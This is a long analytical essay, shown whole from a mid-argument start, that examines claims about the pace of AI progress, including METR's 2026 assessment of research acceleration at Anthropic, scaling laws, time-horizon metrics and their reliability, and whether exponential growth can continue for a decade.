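This sum reproduces his figure, but it gives each whole decade a pace that progress reaches only at the decade's end. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is

∫₀¹⁰⁰ 2^(t/10) dt = (10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

The gap between the two totals is trivial compared with the effect of assuming that the pace doubles each decade, which accounts for almost the whole result. At a constant pace, the century would bring 100 years of progress. If the pace doubled every 20 years, it would bring about 890 years, and if it doubled every five years, about 7.6 million.

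Kurzweil supported that assumption with the shrinking gaps between historical milestones and with adoption times. The telephone took decades to reach wide use, and the mobile phone took about a decade. Neither is strong evidence, because people who list milestones tend to remember more of the recent ones, and a product can spread quickly because the networks and shops it needs were already built for earlier products.

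Kurzweil's best-documented trend, the growth of computing power per dollar, doesn't support his assumption that the pace of progress doubles every decade, on either a logarithmic or an ordinary scale. According to his essay, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the 20th century and every year by its end. On a logarithmic scale, the pace tripled within a century. If it tripled again at a steady exponential rate over the 21st century, that century would contain about 180 years of progress at the pace of 2000. On an ordinary scale, when a quantity doubles every year, its yearly gain also doubles every year, which is ten times as often as Kurzweil assumed. A pace that doubles once a decade lies between the two, and it isn't clear what quantity it describes.

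By Kurzweil's formula, the years from 2000 to 2026 brought roughly 73 years of progress at the rate of 2000. There is no agreed index of technology as a whole to test this against.

### A century in a decade

More recent claims of this type are smaller and more specific about what they compare. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make in 5 to 10 years the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100. He called this the "compressed 21st century". The pace is tenfold if 50 years of progress takes 5 years or 100 takes 10, but the ranges allow anything from fivefold (50 years in 10) to twentyfold (100 years in 5).

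Amodei's reference rate is the progress human biologists would have made without powerful AI, which nobody will be able to observe once such AI exists. He starts counting years only when it arrives. He also assumes that much of the physical world will not speed up. Cells and animals will still take time to grow and clinical trials will still need patients, and he counts these delays among the limits on what more intelligence can do. He offers a list of outcomes instead of an index, including the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan. People could check such a list, but they could not tell from a missed item whether the pace was two or eight times the old one.

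In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought make the broader claim that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years, which puts the first Moon landing in 1929. Their comparison covers technology in general and uses the pace of human research as its baseline. They keep the speed of human decision-making unchanged because they are concerned that governments would have a tenth of the usual time to respond to each new technology.

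Their argument relies on growth in research effort. Human effort grows by a few per cent a year, while the amount of research AI systems can do has been growing many times faster. As a rough calculation, suppose steady technological progress requires research effort to grow 4% a year, since each advance is harder to find than the last. A century of progress then needs effort to grow about 50-fold. To compress that century into ten years, effort would have to grow 48% a year. That is modest compared with the growth of training compute, but the calculation assumes that AI effort can replace human effort everywhere and that no experiment has a minimum duration. Amodei's delays are exceptions to the second assumption.

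Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse all describe a future pace of progress, for which they had no data. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, tried to measure the pace in this unit as it happened.

### What METR examined at Anthropic

METR worked with Anthropic, at the company's invitation, from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI and whether anything would soon stop it. According to an Associated Press report carried by NDTV, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them.

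According to the list of data that Mowshowitz quotes, METR saw:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- past gains in algorithmic efficiency and training compute for several areas of work
- headcount, lines of code and spending on AI agents
- internal surveys in which staff estimated how much AI sped up their work

METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on a range of topics, excluding the most sensitive, and Anthropic withheld a small number of items. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. METR worked from Anthropic's records of how they performed.

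The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained AECI points before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By METR's account, Anthropic gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as it had in the two years between October 2023 and October 2025.

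Three of the models used to estimate the later slope were unreleased. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), they are called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the report, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. METR could put them on the same timeline as public models because it knew when each had become available to most of Anthropic's staff. Using internal availability dates also reduces the distortion that shrinking release delays cause in public data.

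The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of models. METR also repeated the analysis with other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and the ratio then ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Changing the assumed distribution stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others, so this range shows how a nonlinear change of scale affects the ratio on real data.

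METR based its overall judgement on more than the AECI. Most of the project's staff concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and some of the team disagreed with the majority. A task is well-specified if a computer program or a language model can grade the result, so the judgement doesn't cover work whose quality is hard to check.

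### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it subjectively estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic's own use of AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. If the pace doubled, the other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the reference rate, and AI would have made research about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without it.

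The argument for 80% rests partly on timing. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the slope changed at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. A burst of hiring or a single research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but she reports that such explanations don't account for how long it has lasted. The interviews provide a plausible mechanism. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that testing an idea used to take a day or two of preparation, so colleagues skipped some experiments. With help from AI, they now test far more ideas.

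Another employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. When a company hires because its revenue is rising while its AI tools also improve, it is hard to separate the two effects using that company's history alone.

In informal Slack polls, staff also said that, on average, the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. The figure is still compatible with the pace of progress having doubled. If staff work takes up 55% of the time needed to produce a better model, and training runs and other waiting take the rest, making all the staff work 12 times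 faster would make the whole process about twice as fast.

### Objections to the twofold figure

Anthropic may have been catching up. A company that trails its rivals can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have shown to work, so its pace is weak evidence of how fast the frontier moves. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. Epoch AI's public index gives this reading some support, because a single rate of 14 points a year fits its record scores from September 2024 to September 2026, a period that includes the month when Anthropic's line bends. METR offers another explanation for the gap, which is that Anthropic's models were less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

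Tadepalli, whose model of AI research appears in the discussion of multiplied trends, tested the catch-up explanation with public data. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. However, public data don't include companies' newest internal models, so outsiders can't make the full comparison. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to claims about the pace of AI in general, while a company's own past, if it was normal, is a better reference for claims about how AI affects research inside that company.

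METR lists reasons to think Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make the denominator too small. In an earlier calculation that split the trend at Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that its index had risen 15.5 points a year before the split and 28.8 after, a ratio of 1.9. If the normal rate had been 20 points a year, the same later gain would give a ratio of only 1.4. Moving the split to Opus 4.6, just over two months later, gave slopes of 15.7 and 67.4 and a ratio of 4.3, because the second line then covered little more than the jump to Mythos Preview.

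The philosopher Toby Ord bases his objection on that step. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for the jump, he finds that the scores show progress about 1.4 times as fast as before. His calculation is separate from METR's comparison with all developers, but the results agree. METR's finding on compute doesn't refute his objection, because a company can increase its use of compute in large steps while the long-run trend stays the same.

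Models that came after Mythos are a better test. If progress had returned to its old pace after a single jump, adding later models should have lowered the estimated speed-up. Instead, the estimate rose from 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the newer unreleased models. There are only a few such models, so this is evidence of a lasting change, but not proof. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gives a different reply. He says the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion and were just the part Anthropic did not redact.

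Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could say where a finding relied on hidden material, but it concedes that the public has to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. His reason may be good, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to test the 80% share in particular, because the public scores contain almost no information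 about causes.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano object that Anthropic's inputs were rising as well. A company that hires more researchers and runs more experiments can improve its models faster without anyone becoming more productive. But if an index rises with the logarithm of compute, constant exponential growth in compute makes the index rise in a straight line. For inputs to make that line steeper, they would have to grow faster than before, and METR is confident that training compute did not.

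Staff and spending on AI agents are harder to rule out as causes of the faster pace. METR had figures for both, but outsiders can't see everything it used to weigh the possible causes. Spending on computing for agents is also itself an input to progress. Someone predicting when the next model will arrive can ignore this, because progress is faster whatever it costs. But a forecast that extends the faster pace over ten years has to assume that Anthropic will keep paying for that computing.

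The AECI may also understate progress. METR notes evidence that real-world effects have sometimes grown faster than the index, and that some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores have not accelerated much even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems. A scale built from benchmark questions cannot easily measure advances beyond its hardest question.

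Different estimates of the pace imply very different amounts of growth over a decade. The table shows how much a quantity that had been growing a thousand-fold per decade at the reference rate would grow in ten years at the new pace.

| Estimate of the pace | Speed-up | Decade factor |
|---|---|---|
| Reference rate | 1 | 1,000 |
| AECI, lowest result under other difficulty assumptions | 1.1 | 2,000 |
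| AECI with all developers, or Ord's allowance for Mythos | 1.4 | 16,000 |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 500,000 |
| METR, overall judgement | 2 | 1 million |
| METR, high figure that would not surprise it | 3 | 1 billion |

The evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, particularly since Epoch AI's April 2026 study also found acceleration using different data. But the evidence for a factor of two rather than 1.4 depends heavily on material that only METR and Anthropic have seen. One year of faster progress is also weak evidence of how fast progress will be over the next nine.

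### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

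The version of the policy in force in 2025 measured progress as growth in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model, with the average from early 2018 to early 2024 as the reference rate. Anthropic estimated that average at 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one meant growth of 35², or roughly a thousand-fold. Epoch AI's compute trend and a threefold yearly gain in algorithms together imply fifteenfold yearly growth, and at that rate two years of progress would take 225-fold growth.

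METR used the AECI and a later reference period. The change of scale may not affect the ratio, because the AECI is a linear rescaling of the logarithm of effective compute if capability rises in proportion to that logarithm, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes. The change of period could matter more, since a slow reference period makes the threshold easier to reach. The older wording also referred to the best model in the world, which would exclude progress that only let Anthropic catch up with its rivals.

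METR had doubts about Anthropic's own reporting well before the November assessment. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In September, before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) examined whether AI had "dramatically accelerated" research at Anthropic during that model's development. Mowshowitz recalls that the estimate in the model's system card was a speed-up of at least 1.5.

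In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also included the statement that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

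An estimate of 1.97 can't show whether the company was below the threshold of 2 when reasonable changes to the analysis move the result by tenths or more. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better, and that the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

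On the day METR published, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised a report within weeks that would give Anthropic's own analysis and explain where the company stood relative to the policy. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since declared, in a filing for its stock market listing, that the threshold has been crossed, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company is still evaluating the implications, according to Rodriguez.

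## What a doubling says about capability

Doubling a model's training compute does not make the model twice as good on any measure in common use. It lowers the model's error by a small and fairly predictable fraction. Language models learn by predicting the next token of a text, and researchers track their error as the loss, which is roughly the model's average surprise at the token that really comes next. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of compute, a relationship that the field calls a scaling law:

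L = a × C^(−0.05)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a is a constant. The exponent applies when the developer picks the best model size for each amount of compute.

### What more compute buys

Since 10^(−0.05) is 0.89, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%. A loss of 3.00 falls to 2.67 after the first tenfold increase, and then to 2.38, 2.12, 1.89, 1.69 and 1.50. The sixth increase lowers the loss by only 0.18, compared with 0.33 for the first, although it adds 100,000 times as much compute. Halving the loss takes a million-fold increase. At the recent rate, training compute grows 9.8 million-fold in a decade, which would cut the loss by 55%.

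Toby Ord interprets these curves as showing severely diminishing returns. In his view, each extra unit of compute adds very little accuracy, and progress has looked fast because companies kept multiplying their spending.

The more favourable reading counts only the error that a better model could avoid. No model could reach a loss of zero, because a sentence can usually continue in several ways and even a perfect predictor would often guess wrong. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated the lowest possible loss at about 1.7 for their data. Their fit implies that each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the error above that level. Halving the avoidable error then takes about 90 times the compute instead of a million times, and a decade of compute growth at the recent rate would remove more than 90% of it.

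The loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict. Learning long division improves a model's predictions on very few of them, so a useful new skill may hardly change the average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to a model's capability score. Each such increase in score moves another set of tasks from mostly failed to mostly solved.

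Both readings can be right. The return on each dollar has fallen steeply, but the return on each year has held up because spending grew exponentially. Whether the next tenfold increase in spending is worthwhile depends on the tasks it unlocks, which can't be determined from the shape of the loss curve. A company can reasonably pay ten times as much for an improvement of the same size if the new tasks are worth ten times as much to its customers.

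### The claim of 5,000 times

Measures of output seem to avoid this problem because they track what a model can do, but they can lead to a different mistake. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates METR's data for 2019 to 2025 on the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success, which doubled about every seven months. It concludes that by 2030 AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" and 200 times as capable as GPT-5.

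The arithmetic is correct. A factor of 5,000 is 12.3 doublings, which take 86 months at one doubling every seven months. Eighty-six months after GPT-4's release in March 2023 is May 2030.

The length of the tasks AI can complete, measured in human working time, is what doubles. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes at 50% success. Horizons are four to six times shorter at 80% success, so its 80% horizon was between 40 seconds and a minute. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives 56 to 83 hours. The forecast is therefore that by 2030 AI will complete four in five software tasks that take a person one and a half to two working weeks, whereas GPT-4 managed tasks of about a minute. Unlike "5,000 times more capable", this prediction is clear and testable.

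As a prediction about task length, a 5,000-fold increase over GPT-4 may be too low. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, 240 to 360 times GPT-4's. About four more doublings would complete the 5,000-fold increase, and at the recent pace of one every four months, that would happen in the second half of 2027.

How much more capable one model is than another depends entirely on the choice of measure. The two factors that O'Neill and colleagues give imply that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. If they had used the horizons for 50% success, which are about 4 minutes and 3 hours, they would have got 45 times. The same article cites a test framework covering ten cognitive domains, on which GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, about twice as much. They add that it "remains to be seen" whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

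METR's formula for the time horizon offers a better translation. Rearranged, it says that a model's odds of success on a task (successes divided by failures) are

odds = (h / t)^β

where h is the model's 50% horizon and t the length of the task. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is at the edge of the range METR found. Doubling the horizon then doubles the odds of success on every task.

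| Success rate before | After one doubling | After four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 14% |
| 20% | 33% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% | 94% |
| 90% | 95% | 99.3% |

A single doubling noticeably improves a model's performance on tasks near the limit of its ability, but has little effect on other tasks. Someone whose work consists of tasks the model already completes nine times out of ten, or almost never completes, may not notice the change. Four doublings are enough for a model to go from usually failing at a task to usually completing it.

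### Longer tasks and harder tasks

The formula assumes that tasks get harder for AI in step with the logarithm of the time people need. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, whose reanalysis of METR's data appears in the discussion of the time horizon, tested that assumption by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve:

log odds = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The number α is an AI model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a monotone spline, a smooth curve built from several pieces that can rise at any rate but never fall. A second version follows item response theory more closely and gives every task its own difficulty, so two tasks of equal length can differ. It also allows for related tasks being hard or easy together.

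To check that the curves were not just following noise, they were repeatedly fitted to four-fifths of the 79 task families and used to predict results on the remaining fifth. Both versions of the curve predicted better than the straight line on all twelve measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to be sure of.

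The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range vary a good deal in difficulty, but their length hardly predicts it. A model therefore needs only a small gain in ability to extend its horizon from 2 minutes to 30, which is almost four doublings.

Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results mostly supports METR's chart despite this problem. When they plotted the ability scores α, stretched to fit the same axis, the points fell almost exactly on METR's original ones (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). Their own corrected time horizons matched less well. METR's straight line uses a model's results on all the tasks it attempted, including many far from its limit, so a flat stretch in the middle barely changes the overall score. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability in software tasks, which grew steadily over the years, but its values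 in minutes seem less reliable.

The match is partly luck, since it would have failed if the curve had bent more. Forecasts over a decade depend on a part of the curve that nobody has seen. METR's tasks end at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the straight line. Another flat stretch between a month and a year would let models jump from month-long tasks to year-long ones. A steep stretch could keep them at month-long tasks even if their ability kept growing at the same rate.

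Human time can also be a poor guide to difficulty. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks, and Matthias Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. In such fields β is small, which makes the time horizon extremely sensitive to changes in the success rate. Suppose a model improves from 50% to 60% on tasks of some fixed length, which multiplies its odds of success by 1.5. If β is 1, its horizon also grows by a factor of 1.5. If β is 0.2, its horizon grows 7.6-fold, or nearly three doublings, although users experience the same improvement.

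### Success half the time

In May 2026, METR credited Mythos Preview with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and some commentators took this as a sign that AI progress could no longer be measured. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model had exhausted METR's tasks only at a 50% success standard. The tasks were still hard enough to measure progress at 80%, and even more so at 95%. He considers reliability the main weakness of generative AI, and a chart of 50% success doesn't measure it.

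A β of 1 fits a model that completes 16-hour tasks 50% of the time and 4-hour tasks 80% of the time. With that value, the formula gives the task lengths such a model would complete at higher success rates.

| Success rate | Longest task | Doublings below the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 4 hours | 2 |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes | 3.2 |
| 95% | 51 minutes | 4.2 |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 6.6 |

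Only the first two rows are based on published horizons. Ord proposed a simpler model, in which an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. It gives 14 minutes instead of 10 for 99% success, so the drop is very large under both models.

If all these horizons double at the same rate, the stricter ones follow the 50% horizon with a delay. At one doubling every four months, a model would complete 16-hour tasks with 99% success a little more than two years after another model first completed half of them. Marcus's objection would then affect the timing but not the growth factor over a decade. But the equal rate is an assumption. METR's data show similar growth at 50% and 80%, and can't show much about 99%. With 228 tasks, 99% success means about two failures, so two tasks with faulty instructions or scoring would decide the result. This is a good reason for METR to use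 50%, where single tasks matter less, but it doesn't make 50% the right standard for someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

A model at its 50% horizon mostly has some tasks it can do and others it can't, rather than an even chance at each. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if repeated attempts at the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%. This helps a user who can learn which tasks the model can do, but it also makes retrying after a failure less useful than one might hope.

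Results are less consistent in some everyday settings. ShellBench, a benchmark of personal tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts, gives agents each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored best but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch article. The software around the model also mattered, as Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one environment and 38.1% in another. Marcus similarly argues that much of the recent growth in the time horizon probably came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking. A horizon describes a model together with its tools, so a doubling can come from improvements in either.

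How useful a given success rate is depends largely on how long the work takes to check. Suppose an agent attempts a three-hour task and succeeds 46% of the time, and a person checks the result and redoes the failures. If checking takes half an hour, the person spends 127 minutes on average instead of 180. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is 187 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. The second case is realistic for some work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction.

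### Tidy tasks

Other critics accept the success rates but question the tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR had already published much of the evidence for his first complaint, including a list of systematic differences between its tasks and real work: a program scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins an attempt, and the environment doesn't change unless the agent changes it. METR also rated its longer tasks for messiness. Witkin points out that no model in the original study got above 30% on the messier half, and thinks METR should have made that its main result.

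The newest model in that study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so the 30% is out of date as a description of what AI can do. METR's reply is about the trend, which it found to be similar on its messier and tidier tasks. But Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that the tasks covered a narrow range of messiness. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, while METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A trend that holds at scores of 2 and 6 may not hold at 12. The essay compares this to Wright's law, under which wind turbines and solar panels both get cheaper as more are produced, but at different rates.

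Witkin also argues that models may have seen the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, which supplies most of METR's tasks lasting between a minute and several hours, have public solutions. But leaving out the publicly available tasks made little difference to most models' horizons, though Opus 4.6's was an exception, so this seems a minor problem for the trend as a whole.

His strongest criticism is of how METR measured human completion times. METR recruited the engineers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and Witkin estimates that it had about three successful attempts per task. It also paid by the hour, which he thinks encouraged people to work slowly. But the bonuses he describes encouraged speed. An engineer who completed a task earned a bonus of half the average completion time at the hourly rate, and the fastest earned another bonus worth the full average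 time. On a task that took four hours on average, the fastest person therefore earned six hours' pay in bonuses. Taking an extra hour earned one more hour's pay but put the four-hour speed bonus at risk. Engineers with no chance of being fastest still had a reason to work slowly.

If METR's engineers were slow or unrepresentative, "16 hours" could be far off as an estimate of how long ordinary professionals would take, but the growth rate would be affected less. If the true times were a third of METR's at every task length, every point on the chart would move down by 1.6 doublings, or six months of progress at the recent pace, and the slope would stay the same.

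### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam uses data from AI companies' own offices to calculate that agents doing real work reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's horizons are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer. By his comparison, the original *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, overestimated the lengths by a factor of more than 100. Naam also thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

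The Google figure comes from a single chart that the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers one period, so it says nothing about growth. OpenAI has published more, first in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 6 September, and then in a November update with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The update gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own:

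| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These numbers allow a rough check of Naam's result. Placing each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and fitting METR's formula to the two points gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. The 16 minutes matches Naam's figure partly by accident, since he adjusted OpenAI's data upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, but it confirms that his figure is about the right size. The gap is also large at 50% success, where recent press reports put the best models at about a working week on METR's new tasks, 18 times as long as 2 hours 13 minutes.

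Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of human time. METR's task lengths are based on how long a skilled programmer new to the problem takes. As Naam acknowledges, METR estimated that an expert on the system might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, correcting for the full tenfold difference would shrink Naam's gaps from factors of 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4. Naam considers the remaining gaps significant. They equal about two doublings, or eight months at the recent pace, which would be a modest error for a forecast of this kind. The remaining gaps are probably larger, however, because tenfold is the top of METR's range.

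OpenAI's measure of success adds uncertainty in both directions. For the September report, an AI classifier judged how each task had gone, and the company left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. In the preceding six months, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. They may pick tasks they expect to go well, which raises the success rate, and may assign harder ones as the agents improve, which hides progress. OpenAI warns of such a change in the mix of tasks, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

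The average also hides wide differences between kinds of task. In OpenAI's November update, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving. Watching a training run can take a person hours without being difficult. How long a task takes a person is a weak guide to its difficulty when the tasks are this varied, so a single time horizon for "AI research" may not mean much.

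OpenAI's numbers only partly support the claim that real-world progress is much slower than the benchmarks suggest. Between March and October, the odds of success grew 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. If β equals 1, the horizon doubled every four to five months, close to METR's recent trend. That rate also fits OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, which iXBT reports has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, or one doubling every 3.7 months at five points per doubling.

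Progress looks much slower at 80% success than at 50%, because the curve through the October points is flatter than the one for March. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months. Agents may have become better at long tasks without becoming more dependable on short ones, which would support both Naam and Marcus. Alternatively, some requests may fail whatever the agent's ability. If 15% of requests were impossible or too vague, no agent could exceed 85% overall, and correcting for this would raise October's 80% horizon to just over half an hour.

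Over ten years, the choice between the two standards would matter more than any other question about these data. If each kept its pace, the 50% horizon would grow about 17 million-fold and the 80% horizon less than a hundred-fold. Both rates come from the same four percentages, seven months apart, and the 80% horizon is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table.

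## Whether growth can stay exponential for ten years

A decade factor assumes that a growth rate measured over a few years will hold for ten. Nothing can keep doubling forever, so growth in AI will slow at some point, but that could be two years away or twenty. Growth could also speed up first, if AI takes over more of the work of improving AI.

### Three curves

Three simple equations cover these possibilities. In each, x is the quantity, x₀ is its starting value, t is the time since the start, and r sets the initial growth rate.

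| Curve | Growth per unit of time | Value at time t |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | rx | x₀e^(rt) |
| Logistic | rx(1 − x/K) | K / (1 + (K/x₀ − 1)e^(−rt)) |
| Hyperbolic | rx²/x₀ | x₀ / (1 − rt) |

An exponential curve has a constant doubling time. On a logistic curve, the relative growth rate falls as x approaches the ceiling K. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling, its inflection point, but by then the relative growth rate has halved and the doubling time has doubled. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and x becomes infinite after four years. Real quantities don't become infinite, so hyperbolic growth has to stop before then.

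A logistic curve is almost the same as an exponential one while it is far below its ceiling. Suppose the time horizon is 12 hours today and doubles every four months. The table compares unlimited growth with growth towards ceilings of one working year (about 2,000 hours) and a thousand working years.

| Time from now | Ceiling of 2,000 hours | Ceiling of 2 million hours | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
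| 1 year | 92 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours |
| 2 years | 557 | 768 | 768 |
| 3 years | 1,511 | 6,125 | 6,144 |
| 10 years | 2,000 | 2 million | 12.9 billion |

In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa estimates that the error in a single horizon is usually a factor of two in each direction, and larger for recent models. The curve with the lower ceiling takes about two and a half years to fall a factor of two below the exponential, and by then it has reached half its ceiling. The curve with the higher ceiling does not measurably differ from the exponential for three years, but at ten years it is more than 99.9% lower.

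Using many models averages out some of this error, but the early slowdown is also small. At a tenth of the ceiling, a doubling time that started at 4 months has lengthened only to 4.4 months. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 extends about 20% either way, which is too wide to detect such a change.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical analysis posted on a discussion forum in 2026, fits four shapes to models' ability over time on METR's enlarged task set: a straight line (exponential growth in the horizon), a quadratic and a power law (both faster than exponential), and a curve that levels off. All four fit the data about equally well. On average, the straight line reaches a horizon of 125 years of human work in July 2032 and the quadratic reaches it in December 2029, while the levelling curve almost never does. A METR researcher replied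 that the straight line or a slightly faster power law would probably fit best if the data included models since 2019. The analyst refitted all four shapes to this longer record, and their scores still hardly differed.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fits METR's results at least as well as continued growth. They fitted a sigmoid (logistic) curve to the results of 15 record-setting models, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint. METR had also tried a sigmoid in its original paper, but that curve's inflection point was far in the future.

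A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. On the tasks Ge and colleagues used, the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours, so their curve implies a ceiling of four or five hours.

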